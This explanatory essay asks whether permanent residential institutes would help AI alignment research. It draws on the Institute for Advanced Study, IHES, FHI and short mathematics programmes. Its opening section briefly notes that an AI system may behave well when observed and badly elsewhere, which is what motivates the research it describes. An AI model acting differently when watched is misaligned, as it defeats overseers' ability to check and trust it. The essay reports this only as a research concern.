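# Do permanent residential institutes help a young research field like AI alignment?

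## What is a residential institute, and why might AI alignment want one?

A residential institute is an organisation that brings researchers together to work full time in one place and gives them housing or offices. The best known is the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, which hired Albert Einstein as one of its first professors. Some residents stay for a few weeks and others for the rest of their careers. Mathematicians and physicists have used such institutes for most of a century. AI alignment, a much younger field, has had shared offices and short programmes, and since 2024 some of its researchers have asked for something more lasting.

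### What alignment researchers do, and where

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than people. The main technique in use is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a system tackles problems that its raters cannot follow, a high rating may mean only that the answer looks good. Some alignment researchers therefore study "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They hope that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still follow an argument about a flaw in one of the answers.

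An AI system may also behave well when observed and badly elsewhere. Developers can watch it in training and in tests they design, but Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent*, want principled reasons to expect the same behaviour in long real-world tasks. Theorists look for those reasons by proving results about idealised training procedures and by trying to better explain how neural networks learn.

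AI alignment is a young field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, started in 2000 under another name. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a group at the University of Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, followed in 2005. Most organisations now working on AI safety, the wider field that also covers policy and testing for dangerous capabilities, were founded after 2020.

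The size of the field depends on what counts as alignment work. In June 2026, Nguyen and Barnett, in *PSA* (2026), listed those they knew to be working directly on aligning superintelligent systems: the Alignment Research Center (a nonprofit), probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered researchers at universities or on their own. A reply beneath the post put the number at a few hundred people, because its writer also counted research on current models whose lessons should carry over to stronger ones. One building could hold nearly everyone on the narrow count, but an institute would have to choose whom to admit on the wider one.

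Alignment researchers work for AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for nonprofits, for universities, and for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, and colleagues think that research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Irving co-founded a nonprofit called Resolution (at first Sequent) with members of the institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large group in Berkeley, California. Newcomers often enter the field through short fellowships. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) sorted the projects of four fellowships by research theme, treating each project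 as a bet by senior people on where the field should go.

### The forms a place can take

Permanent posts are research appointments at an institute that last until retirement. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has about thirty permanent professors, who guide the work, and some 200 visitors a year, whom it calls members, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

A thematic programme brings together a chosen group of visitors for one month to one year to work on one subject. Constellation, a centre in Berkeley, once hosted a month-long residency on the internals of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The visitors tried to explain, part by part, how a model produces a given behaviour. They tested their explanations with "causal scrubbing", which replaces the internal signals that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the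 behaviour persists.

Constellation is a hub, meaning shared offices for researchers from several organisations, usually without lodging. It rents desks for short or long periods to people from nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments. A venue is a building rented or lent out for events and short stays, with no research staff of its own. The alignment community's example is Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong.

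An institute's posts, building and programme can each last without the others, though people who talk of a "permanent institute" tend to treat them as one thing. The Institute for Advanced Study had permanent professors for years before it had its own building. When it opened in 1933, Princeton Alumni Weekly reported an endowment of $5 million and the loan of Fine Hall, the university's mathematics building. According to Princeton University Archives' *Dear Mr. Mudd* (2015), the Institute's first building, Fuld Hall, was not complete until 1939. At Constellation, the offices have outlasted a residency on model internals and a bootcamp that taught machine learning to experienced programmers.

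A programme can also recur with different people in a different place. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, ran a fellowship in Washington in autumn 2025 (*DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, 2026). It ran another with different fellows from January to April 2026 (*UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). FHI lasted nineteen years on short renewable contracts.

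A permanent post commits a funder to paying a salary for decades, and a building has to be maintained or sold, whereas a fellowship commits the funder only until the current group leaves. Lock-in is the cost of stopping, moving or changing purpose after committing money.

### The case for a place

FHI closed in April 2024. Within days Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, called for a successor in *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"* (Habryka, 2024). He argued that no place remained where people could think about humanity's future in an open-ended way, in close contact with one another and with practical support. He granted that other organisations had taken up many of FHI's ideas, but said the nearest thing to a home for the work was a small team inside Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that he thought badly suited to it. He offered Lightcone's existing campus. His appeal,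 and most others like it, rests on three benefits that a place is supposed to bring: people meet who otherwise would not, they get uninterrupted time, and knowledge survives when individuals leave.

The plan for Resolution gives the most detailed recent version of the argument that researchers benefit from meeting often. Irving and colleagues expect separate lines of research to fill one another's gaps. For example, studies of how networks learn could show when in training an intervention would change a model's behaviour, and research on oversight could show which behaviour to aim for. If the two groups work in different organisations and exchange ideas every six months, and superintelligence is three years away, they get six exchanges. The argument depends heavily on that deadline, because over thirty years papers and conferences would work almost as well. The founders also plan for some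 colleagues to work remotely from London and Melbourne, so they do not consider one building essential for everybody.

Uninterrupted time is a separate benefit, and it partly competes with conversation. The Institute for Advanced Study promises its visitors both solitary work and dialogue. Their freedom comes mostly from money. According to the institute's *Mission & History*, gifts and endowment income let professors and visitors choose their own subjects. A person grant can give the same freedom, because it pays a researcher to work on whatever he or she judges best, usually for several years, without requiring a move. A project grant gives less freedom, because it pays for a stated piece of work over a fixed period. A residential institute might add to what a grant provides by gathering a number of people who are free at the same time.

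In the comments on Habryka's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had spent time at FHI, imagined a visitor with a model of how aliens might build human-level AI. He guessed that people at Constellation would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work, while people at FHI would have spent three hours at a whiteboard and drafted a paper. He called this a caricature. Someone who works at Constellation replied that employment was the bigger cause, since most people there have jobs to do, while FHI paid for self-directed research. Cotton-Barratt agreed that jobs mattered but thought they did so mainly by shaping the culture. On either account, working near each other does little for people who have no time to follow up on a conversation.

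One hope is that a permanent institute will preserve knowledge that nobody writes down. Irving and colleagues observe that judgement about which theorem to prove or which experiment to run comes from long experience and intensive mentorship. Permanent professors can pass this judgement on while visitors come and go. But Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and its founders concede that this may reduce the openings for them. Gathering experienced researchers in one organisation could thus interrupt the transfer of knowledge that an institute is meant to secure. An institute can also protect knowledge against the departure of individuals only while the institute itself survives. According to Habryka, FHI closed after the university had frozen its hiring and blocked its fundraising. Its central concepts, such as existential risk, live on in books and online,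 but the daily work beside the people who developed them stopped.

Habryka expected that he could raise the money, but he was less sure that enough excellent researchers would come. He noted that Bostrom's taste in problems had mattered a great deal. Cotton-Barratt added that Bostrom had cut short seminar discussions of things that did not matter, turned away applicants who would have added only a little, and attracted visitors with his good ideas. He therefore thought a new institute should look for people who could do this, perhaps among ten to thirty candidates, before counting expressions of interest. Another commenter objected that Bell Labs and the Institute for Advanced Study had flourished without star researchers as directors. Cotton-Barratt replied that he meant the research leader, who need not run the institute.

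He also thought the need had changed. For years FHI had been one of very few places where anyone could discuss these subjects seriously, but by 2024 there were many more.

He suggested starting with short stays rather than a small group. Good researchers hesitate to change job or city for an organisation before they know who its members will be, but many would come for a week or two. If those weeks went well, the organisers could offer well-paid fellowships of one to three months, with everyone present at once, and only then consider a permanent group. He added that they might also stop at the fellowships, since a constant supply of new people could turn out to be more productive. The plan suits a funder who worries about lock-in, because each stage yields evidence before the next, larger commitment. Lightcone could consider it because it already had a campus, whereas a group without one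 would have to rent.

### Telling an institute's effect from its guest list

All of this describes what a place could do. Whether places have in fact started new fields is a historical question, and a famous discovery at an institute does not settle it, since the discoverer may have arrived with the idea half finished. Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did the key work begin there?
2. Had the participants already begun it elsewhere?
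3. Would they probably have met anyway?
4. Did the field outlast the programme?

An institute has its strongest claim to credit when the key work was done there, the work had not begun before anyone arrived, the participants would not have met anyway, and the field lasted. Key work here means the results, methods or texts that later researchers treat as their starting point. Earlier papers, drafts and letters can usually settle whether the work had already begun. Whether the participants would have met anyway is rarely certain. Researchers who trained at the same two universities and attend the same conferences would probably have found each other, though perhaps some years later, and that delay can matter. Checking whether the field lasted helps distinguish a new field from a lively summer, but it is weak evidence alone, because a field may flourish for reasons unrelated to the institute.

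Before founding Resolution, the UK team and Timaeus had worked together from separate organisations, and Irving and colleagues name that experience as a main reason for joining forces. The collaboration is evidence that their two lines of research complement each other, but not that they needed a common employer to begin working together.

Even a careful history of an institute can mislead if it looks only at the people who went there, because an institute can look productive simply by admitting people who were already productive. This is called a selection effect. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. A hundred of them are exceptional, each with a 30 per cent chance of producing a major result in the next ten years, and each of the other 900 has a 2 per cent chance. The field will produce about 48 major results, or 4.8 for every hundred researchers. Now suppose an institute admits 50 of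 the exceptional people and does nothing to help them. They will still produce about 15 results, or 30 per hundred, and the director can truthfully report that members are about six times as productive as the field.

If the institute does help, and its 50 members produce 18 results instead of 15, the true gain is 3. Fifty average researchers would have produced 2.4, so comparing the members with them would credit the institute with a gain of 15.6.

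The Institute for Advanced Study reports that 44 of the 62 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have been among its professors and members. The professors choose the members, and part of their skill is choosing likely medallists. The total also includes people whose prize-winning work came before or after their stay. FHI selected its long-serving staff twice, first by hiring them and then by extending their contracts after seeing their work. In a history that Habryka quotes, FHI researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that about 30 per cent of those it hired got an extension when their first contract ended.

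A fairer comparison would be between members and people who narrowly missed admission or declined an offer. Good selection is useful to a funder, but the same committee could pick the same 50 people and give them grants to work at home. In the example, the benefit of the place itself is the 3 extra results, which have to be weighed against the cost of running it.

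## What did permanent posts at mathematics institutes produce?

The Institute for Advanced Study has had permanent professors since 1933, and the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), near Paris, adopted the idea in 1958. Both produced important mathematics, but it is harder to tell how much of it came from ideas the professors already had when they arrived.

### Flexner's plan

The founders of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Fuld, originally wanted to endow a medical school. They had sold their Newark department store to Macy's in 1929, and their advisers went to Abraham Flexner, who had inspected every medical school in the United States and Canada. According to Stern, in *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study 1930-1950*, Flexner replied that Newark lacked the university and the hospital that such a school would need,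 and began describing the university he dreamed of, which would admit only graduate students. In April 1930 it emerged that the founders were not ready to pay for that, so Flexner settled on an institute whose only students would already hold doctorates.

Scholars at Flexner's Institute for Advanced Study would teach no classes and do no administration, and the endowment would mean they didn't have to apply for grants. Flexner also wanted the Institute to stay small and flexible. The historian George Dyson, who grew up there as the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson and later worked through its archives, thinks Flexner imagined each school as little more than one brilliant person in a permanent post (*Oral History Project Interview Transcript*, 2010). When that person died, a different subject would replace theirs.

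Mathematics came first partly because it was cheap. The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute* (1957) put the endowment at about $18 million, too little to excel in many subjects. But in mathematics, a few professors and their visitors could follow all the important current research.

### What the first professors brought with them

Flexner wanted people who were already at the top of their field. He offered George Birkhoff of Harvard, reputedly the best American mathematician, $20,000 a year, an unprecedented academic salary. Birkhoff accepted twice but changed his mind both times and stayed at Harvard. Steve Batterson, who wrote a book on the early faculty, tells the story in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Opening Day, October 2, 1933*.

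Three of the five people Flexner hired were already working in Princeton. Oswald Veblen moved from Princeton University to the Institute with a 50 per cent pay rise and kept the same office. James Alexander came from the same department, after Flexner let the university choose whether to lose him or Solomon Lefschetz. John von Neumann, who was 29, split his year between Princeton and Berlin, and Princeton University was trying to hire him full time. The other two, Albert Einstein and Hermann Weyl, were new to the town.

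Einstein had published the general theory of relativity in 1915. At the Institute he wrote a 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that drew attention to quantum entanglement, but he spent most of his last twenty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that never worked. Weyl had done his main work on symmetry in the 1920s, and at Princeton he wrote a standard book on it.

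Von Neumann did more at the Institute for Advanced Study than either of them, though it is hard to say how much credit the Institute deserves. It lists the foundations of game theory among its achievements. But von Neumann had proved the theory's first central theorem by 1928, in Germany, and he wrote its founding book, published in 1944, with Oskar Morgenstern, an economist at Princeton University. If the university had won the contest for von Neumann, the two men would still have lived in the same town and might have written the book anyway.

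The Institute made its clearest difference to the refugees. Weyl, whose wife was Jewish, accepted and declined its offer by telegram several times in January 1933 and finally asked to stay in Germany. Hitler became chancellor that month. Flexner had already given Weyl's place to von Neumann, but he took Weyl as well. Einstein accepted on condition that the Institute also hire his Jewish collaborator Walther Mayer, who could not find work in Germany. Few American universities were hiring during the Depression, so without the Institute some of the refugees' mathematical work might have stopped.

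### Von Neumann's computer

The project that least resembled the rest of the Institute's work also came from a permanent professor, von Neumann. During the war he had worked on the atomic bomb and had seen ENIAC, an electronic calculator that the University of Pennsylvania was building for the army. Technicians had to spend days reconnecting cables to give ENIAC a new task. Von Neumann wanted a machine that would store its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so that people could give it a new task by changing only what was in memory.

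The Institute for Advanced Study's *An Artificially Created Universe*, an extract from George Dyson's book *Turing's Cathedral*, describes how the Institute's computer worked. Forty cathode-ray tubes each stored 1,024 binary digits. The machine fetched a forty-digit "word" in 24 microseconds by reading the same position in all forty tubes at once. A word could hold a number or instructions, so a program could change its own instructions as it ran. About a dozen engineers in their twenties and thirties built the computer in under five years for less than $1 million. The Institute provided staff, a building and some money, but the Army, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for most of it, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*.

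Von Neumann argued for building the computer at a place devoted to pure research. He told the director that government laboratories were making devices for narrow purposes and that a company's routines would keep it from making a fresh start. The results partly support his argument. By March 1953 other laboratories had completed eight copies. The first big job at Princeton was military, sixty days of continuous calculation for the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1951. Scientists then used the machine to study the evolution of stars and to simulate natural selection among strings of digits. A group under the meteorologist Jule Charney worked on forecasting weather by computation. One of its members, Norman Phillips, used the computer to simulate the circulation of the whole atmosphere, and today's climate models descend from that simulation.

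Many of the permanent professors disliked von Neumann's plan. It would triple the School of Mathematics' budget, and the Institute expected mathematicians to leave their wartime applied work behind. Elias Lowe, who studied ancient handwriting, cabled the director, Frank Aydelotte: "Mathematicians in our wing? Over my dead body!" Aydelotte backed the plan anyway because he feared losing von Neumann. The New York Review of Books' review of Dyson's book names Harvard and IBM as the likely rivals for him.

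Von Neumann left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954, planned to move on to the University of California, and died in February 1957. That summer the Institute handed the computer to Princeton University. (Accounts of its last day differ, from July 1958 to some time in 1960.) According to the Harvard Crimson, the Institute reasoned at the time that designing the machine had been a problem worthy of von Neumann, but that companies were now improving on it and looking after an old laboratory instrument was no longer "advanced study". Freeman Dyson said that the "snobs took their revenge". His son agrees that the official argument has merit, but thinks four to six people could have kept the subject alive there. The Institute did not have another computer until the astronomer John Bahcall brought one in around 1970.

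George Dyson is the main source for the story, and he is not neutral. Physics World's *Von Neumann's computer* (2012) called his book "fascinating but flawed" and too close to a child's view of events. The two explanations are compatible, however, because the professors who remained had never wanted computing there and also sincerely thought it was not advanced study.

By the four questions in the previous section, the project has a mixed claim to have started a field. The stored-program idea did not begin at the Institute. Von Neumann had set it out in a 1945 report that drew on the work of ENIAC's inventors, and by the end of that year Alan Turing had written a fairly complete design for a similar machine at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. The Independent's *Julian Bigelow* (2003), an obituary of von Neumann's chief engineer,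 counts about half a dozen early projects. Machines in Manchester and Cambridge ran stored programs before the Princeton machine did. Stored-program computers would have arrived without the Institute, perhaps with less uniform designs.

The claim is stronger for computational meteorology. The computer project brought Charney's group together, and it is harder to name another place where meteorologists in the late 1940s could have worked beside the people building such a machine. The field also outlived the project, but at other institutions. Charney and Phillips moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956.

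Von Neumann's permanent post gave him enough standing to start work that most of his colleagues opposed. But their posts were permanent too, and none of the engineers or meteorologists became a professor, so after he left nobody on the faculty was likely to defend it. An alignment institute would run a similar risk if it gave lifelong posts to the leading researchers in today's approaches, because they would still be judging new approaches in thirty years.

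George Dyson says that the schools have grown too large to stop, contrary to Flexner's plan. The Institute did drop some subjects when it was smaller. In 1949 it merged its School of Economics and Politics into a School of Historical Studies, because it had few facilities for statistics and felt remote from current affairs. The subjects it kept needed little data or equipment.

### Do such posts make good scientists unproductive?

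Richard Hamming worked for thirty years at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. In his talk *You and Your Research* (1986), he said that the Institute for Advanced Study "has ruined more good scientists than any institution has created". He compared people's work before they arrived with their work afterwards, which he thought was good but no longer superb. He thought fame left them willing to work only on great problems, and that comfortable conditions are often bad for research.

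Richard Feynman watched the Institute's professors in the 1940s while he was at Princeton University. In *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1984), he describes people chosen for their brains who sit in a lovely house by the woods with no classes and no obligations. When ideas don't come, he says, they have nothing else to do and feel guilty or depressed, with too little real activity and challenge to shake them out of it. Feynman wanted to teach because a class gave him something useful to do when his research was stuck, and students' questions sometimes led him back to problems worth thinking about.

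Hamming's comparison is flawed because the selection effect that makes an institute's members look better than the rest of their field also makes them look worse than their own past. Suppose 1,000 equally able mathematicians each have a one in ten chance of a major result in any decade. About 100 of them will have one in the first decade, and an institute hires 20 of those. About two of the 20 will produce another in the next decade, even if the posts have no effect. An observer like Hamming would conclude that the institute had ruined the other 18. Real mathematicians differ in ability, so the real drop would be smaller, but any institute that hires people for their best work should expect one.

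Feynman proposes a cause that one could look for, so his argument does not depend on comparing researchers' work before and after they took up a post. The closest large study is of ordinary university tenure. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) follows the publications of about 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, covering at least five years on either side. Output rose steeply and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards it held up in laboratory subjects and typically fell in the others. Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* lists mathematics among the subjects where it fell, but not physics. Giorgio Tripodi suggested to the magazine that collaborative teams and steady funding may keep laboratory scientists publishing, while mathematicians depend more on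 themselves.

The fall in papers after tenure is weak support for Feynman's idea that people need some outside demand on them, because tenured professors still teach, and he thought teaching met that need. Candidates for tenure also have good reason to hurry papers into print, so the fall may be a return to normal. And the number of papers is a poor measure of a post meant to let people spend years on one hard problem. Tripodi and colleagues also found that academics produced more novel work after tenure, though fewer highly cited papers. A defender of permanent posts could fairly call that a good result, because a new field needs novel work even though most of it fails.

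Defenders can also point to mathematicians whose work did not decline, such as Armand Borel. He became a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in 1957, at 34, and retired from it. In 1991 he won the American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for lifelong contributions. The citation, quoted in the Institute's *Armand Borel 1923–2003*, credits him with the empirical base for "a great swath of modern mathematics". One career cannot refute a claim about averages, but it shows that a post without duties need not end a mathematician's best work.

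The defenders also reply that the professors are not the main product, since visitors far outnumber them. Borel himself first came as a visitor. The National Academy of Sciences' *Armand Borel* (2024) notes that he was there from 1952 to 1954, the same years as the German mathematician Friedrich Hirzebruch. The two wrote a long series of papers together, and during the stay Hirzebruch proved a theorem, now named after him, that linked the algebra of a shape to its topology. George Dyson and his father, Freeman, both thought the young people who come for a year were the most important part of the Institute. Freeman, who held a permanent post there for 41 years, apparently said that it would be fine with no permanent faculty at all. The objection is that somebody has to choose the visitors and give them a reason to come. Permanent professors can do both, as Vladimir Voevodsky did with the 2012–13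 year on univalent foundations, a proposed new basis for mathematics.

### Grothendieck's seminar

Flexner had hired mostly people in their forties and fifties who had already done their great work, but IHES hired Alexander Grothendieck at thirty, when he had just begun his. The businessman Léon Motchane started the institute with donations from French companies and promised researchers complete freedom. When some of the companies asked for a say in the research, he refused, and they withdrew. By the late 1960s the French government had become the main funder.

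Shared workplaces were new to French mathematicians, who had worked at home and met at seminars, according to IHES's account of its early years. French universities put up their first shared buildings for mathematicians only in the mid-1960s. After IHES moved to Bures-sur-Yvette, outside Paris, Grothendieck held his seminar in a former music pavilion that was also the library.

His subject was algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The equation x² + y² = 1 gives a circle if x and y are real numbers. A number theorist may instead want its solutions in arithmetic modulo 7, where the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again. There are eight, and they look nothing like a circle. Grothendieck replaced the set of solutions with an object called a scheme. To build it, he took all the polynomials in x and y with whole-number coefficients, treated x² + y² as equal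 to 1, and made a space whose points are the "prime ideals" of that system, which are analogous to prime numbers. This space contains the solutions modulo 7 and every other prime, so a single theorem can cover them all.

Grothendieck wanted to prove André Weil's 1949 conjecture that the number of solutions to equations in finite arithmetic follows rules that depend on the holes in the corresponding shape over the complex numbers. A proof seemed to require a way of counting holes that worked in finite arithmetic. The seminar developed one, called étale cohomology, mainly in 1963–64, when he ran the seminar with Michael Artin and Jean-Louis Verdier.

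The seminar ran for most of the 1960s. Grothendieck set the programme and gave many of the lectures. Others gave the rest and wrote up the notes, which fill thousands of pages. Besides Artin and Verdier, the participants included Michel Demazure, Michel Raynaud, Luc Illusie, Pierre Berthelot and Pierre Deligne. Most were young mathematicians who lived in or near Paris and held posts at other institutions. Jean Dieudonné, the other professor appointed in 1958, wrote much of a companion treatise on the foundations.

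In 1970 Grothendieck learned that about 5 per cent of the institute's operating money came from the French defence ministry. Gualtieri (2026) recounts in *Survivre et Vivre* that his colleagues would not give it up, and he resigned. That summer in Montreal he helped found a group that campaigned against the arms industry and environmental destruction. A permanent post commits the institute but leaves the professor free to go. After Grothendieck left, the seminar did not continue, and the treatise stopped after four of its thirteen planned parts.

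IHES has a stronger claim than the Institute for Advanced Study to have helped found a field, though the work had begun earlier. Grothendieck had moved from analysis to algebraic geometry by about 1955, when he began his long correspondence with Jean-Pierre Serre. In 1957 he greatly generalised the theorem that Hirzebruch had proved at Princeton, and in August 1958 he announced his programme at a congress in Edinburgh. Most of the French mathematicians who took part in the programme would probably have met him in Paris anyway, but it still needed years of his full-time work. Grothendieck was stateless, and French universities kept their permanent chairs for citizens. IHES could ignore that rule because it was private. A long personal grant and a borrowed lecture room might have done as much, but nobody in France was offering him that in 1958.

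The field did well after Grothendieck left. Deligne became a professor at IHES in 1970, and in 1973 he proved the last and hardest of Weil's conjectures using methods the seminar had developed.

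## What did short mathematics programmes produce?

Grothendieck spent twelve years at IHES, but most mathematicians who go to a research institute stay for a few months, often as part of a thematic programme, and then return to their universities. Such programmes played a part in the early history of univalent foundations, compressed sensing and the Jones polynomial. In all three cases the central idea came before the programme, and the programmes differed in how much they added to it.

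### How a thematic programme works

Usually a few mathematicians from different universities propose a subject for a programme, and the institute's scientific board chooses among the proposals. The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), looks for subjects that could connect fields whose members rarely meet. Tao (2025), a UCLA mathematician who has worked closely with IPAM, describes its usual format as three months of workshops, participant-run seminars and informal conversation.

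Organisers may need a year to prepare a programme. One recent programme brought in forty visiting researchers for a week of tutorials and four week-long workshops, according to IPAM's *What's New*. Tutorials help because people from one field often cannot follow talks in the other. During workshop weeks, talks fill most of the day. In the weeks between, visitors have an office and few obligations beyond a seminar or two.

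Organisers choose many of the visitors themselves. Marc Bezem and Bjørn Ian Dundas, two University of Bergen professors who ran a year-long programme in Oslo, describe how they did this in the Centre for Advanced Study's *Meet the Project*. They began with a few senior scientists, planned around their busy schedules and asked them whom else to invite. They also took two doctoral students. Asking senior scientists for names is a quick way to find people who can work together, but it favours people they already know.

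The visitors keep their university jobs, so the institute pays only for their stay. When they leave, a group working on another subject takes over the offices, so a funder who regrets the choice of subject has lost a year at most.

### The year on univalent foundations

Readers accept a mathematical proof when they can see how to fill in its gaps. Vladimir Voevodsky, a permanent professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, wanted computers to check proofs instead. Programs called proof assistants can do this if the user spells out every step in a formal language. Set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, makes that very laborious.

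Part of the trouble is how equality works in set theory. The quarter turns of a square have the same structure as the hours on a four-hour clock numbered 0 to 3. Three quarter turns followed by two more leave the square where a single turn would, and two hours after three o'clock it is one o'clock. A mathematician who has proved something about one system's structure will use it for the other without comment. In set theory, however, the two are different objects, so a strict proof needs a translation between them. Voevodsky's univalence axiom lets mathematicians treat two objects with the same structure as equal, so anything they prove about the clock's structure also holds for the square's turns.

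The axiom came out of a link between two distant subjects, type theory and homotopy theory. Type theory is a logical system in which every object has a type that fixes what one may do with it. Several proof assistants use it, including Coq. Homotopy theory is the study of shapes that one may stretch and bend. If you picture a type as a space and its objects as points, a proof that two objects are equal becomes a path from one point to the other. Mathematicians can then use what they know about paths to reason about equality. They call the combined subject homotopy type theory.

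Voevodsky found this link, and Steve Awodey of Carnegie Mellon University and his student Michael Warren found it independently, as Monroe (2014) reports in *A New Type of Mathematics?* Voevodsky had worked on proof assistants since 2004. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013), a course based on Coq that Andrew Appel taught at Princeton University in autumn 2009 was especially important, and Voevodsky proposed the new foundations in 2010. Early in 2011 he, Awodey and others spent a week at Oberwolfach, a mathematics institute in Germany that hosts short workshops. There, several people who later came to Princeton worked out how to describe circles and spheres directly in type theory. The core of the group had therefore met more than a year before the programme opened.

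The programme, which the Institute for Advanced Study calls a special year, ran from 24 September 2012 to 15 August 2013, according to the Institute's *Univalent Foundations of Mathematics*. Voevodsky and Awodey organised it with Thierry Coquand of the University of Gothenburg, one of Coq's developers. About 25 people were members, and others made short visits.

In the first term Voevodsky lectured every week on type systems, and the participants formed working groups. Andrej Bauer, from the University of Ljubljana, organised one that adapted Coq to the new foundations, and the others had a usable version by the end of the term. A second group, which included Daniel Licata, Peter Lumsdaine and Michael Shulman, translated homotopy theory into type theory and had the computer check the proofs. They calculated many "homotopy groups of spheres", which describe the different ways to wrap one sphere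 around another. Peter Aczel of the University of Manchester started a group to work out how to write such proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, since most mathematicians will not read computer code. His group ended up writing a textbook.

About 25 participants produced the book's 600 pages in a few months, sharing the files on GitHub, a site that programmers use to work on the same code. Shulman later recalled on the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum, that one person made sure everyone used the same typesetting commands for symbols. This let the writers put off arguments about notation, because they could change a symbol throughout the book later. The book lists the year's participants but names no authors. Shulman thought the people who wrote large amounts of it would have fitted around a large table.

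Shulman and Awodey disagree a little about how much the place mattered. Awodey said they were "basically living together on a space ship for nearly a year", with seminars, tea, meals and walks, and that doing everything online would have been very different. Shulman agreed that being together had helped a lot, but thought a group could manage such a book online if one or a few people had a coherent vision and the freedom to edit everything. He pointed out that Wikipedia has a surprisingly consistent style with far more editors.

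Both were talking mainly about the writing. The year also gave the participants months to spend on one subject and let them have Coq ready before they did most of the proofs. The same people would probably have done the same work from their own universities, but with classes to teach, it might have taken them several years.

In 2014 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) gave a project grant to Awodey and the leading participants in the special year. AFOSR's *Homotopy Type Theory* cites the special year as proof that the approach was feasible. The programme thus served as a trial for a larger commitment, which did not require the group to share a building.

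Bezem and several others who had been at Princeton met again at the Oslo programme in 2018–19. Dundas said the Princeton year had inspired the Oslo programme, which was much smaller. He knew Bezem only because of Princeton. While preparing for the special year there, Bezem had started coming to Dundas's mathematics lectures with some colleagues from the informatics department. The Oslo programme went ahead after Voevodsky's death in 2017.

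The Princeton year did not originate the field or introduce its leading figures to each other. The Institute deserves some credit for the idea because Voevodsky held a permanent post there, but Awodey and Warren had reached it too, in Pittsburgh. The strongest case for the year is the book, which is still where many newcomers start. The field has lasted, but univalent foundations have not replaced set theory for most mathematicians, which participants thought could eventually happen. Many mathematicians now use Lean, a proof assistant whose version of type theory contradicts the univalence axiom.

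### Compressed sensing in Los Angeles

An MRI scanner measures how strongly each of many wave patterns is present in an image of the body, and a computer adds the patterns up to make the picture. The measurements take time, and the patient has to lie still. For decades the usual rule was that doubling the resolution meant doubling the number of measurements. Compressed sensing needs fewer measurements than this rule requires because most real images are simpler than their number of pixels suggests, which is also why a phone can compress a photograph.

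Suppose you want to find three numbers, and you know that at least two of them are zero. You measure the first plus the third and get 5, then the second plus the third and get 5 again. Many answers fit, including (5, 5, 0), (4, 4, 1) and (0, 0, 5). Adding up the numbers in each answer, ignoring any minus signs, gives 10, 9 and 5. The smallest total belongs to (0, 0, 5), the only answer with just one nonzero number. With these two measurements, choosing the smallest total always finds the right answer when at most one number is nonzero, so you don't need a third.

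The saving grows with size. Recovering a list of N numbers, K of which are not zero, takes roughly K × log(N/K) random measurements, according to *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count* in What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences. In *From Blackboard to Bedside*, Donoho (2017) gives the example of an image with a million pixels that 10,000 patterns describe completely. A computer can almost certainly recover it from 100,000 random measurements. Searching for the answer with the fewest non-zero numbers would mean trying far too many combinations, but finding the one with the smallest total is a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

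Emmanuel Candès, then at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across the effect in February 2004, according to a magazine article by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. He was trying to clean up a standard test image for medical scanners, and the method reproduced it perfectly from a small fraction of the data. He later said the radiologists he was working with "thought I was fudging". He worked out a rough theory with Justin Romberg, a postdoctoral researcher, but got stuck.

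Candès and Terence Tao had children at the same pre-school, and one day while dropping them off Candès told Tao about the images. Tao set out to find a counterexample. He couldn't, and within a few days he had helped Candès past the obstacle. (Ellenberg has Candès explaining the theory to Tao at a blackboard. Both things may have happened.)

The first paper by Candès, Romberg and Tao, *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2004), is dated 10 June, and Candès (2004) presented its main theorem at a workshop in Oberwolfach in July. IPAM's programme, *Multiscale Geometry and Analysis in High Dimensions*, ran from 7 September to 17 December (IPAM, *Past Programs*), so it cannot have caused the first theorem.

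However, IPAM may have helped earlier. Candès helped organise the programme, so he was probably in touch with the institute while working on the theorem, and in the June paper he and Tao thank IPAM for its hospitality. But they lived in the same city and already knew each other, so they hardly needed an institute to introduce them.

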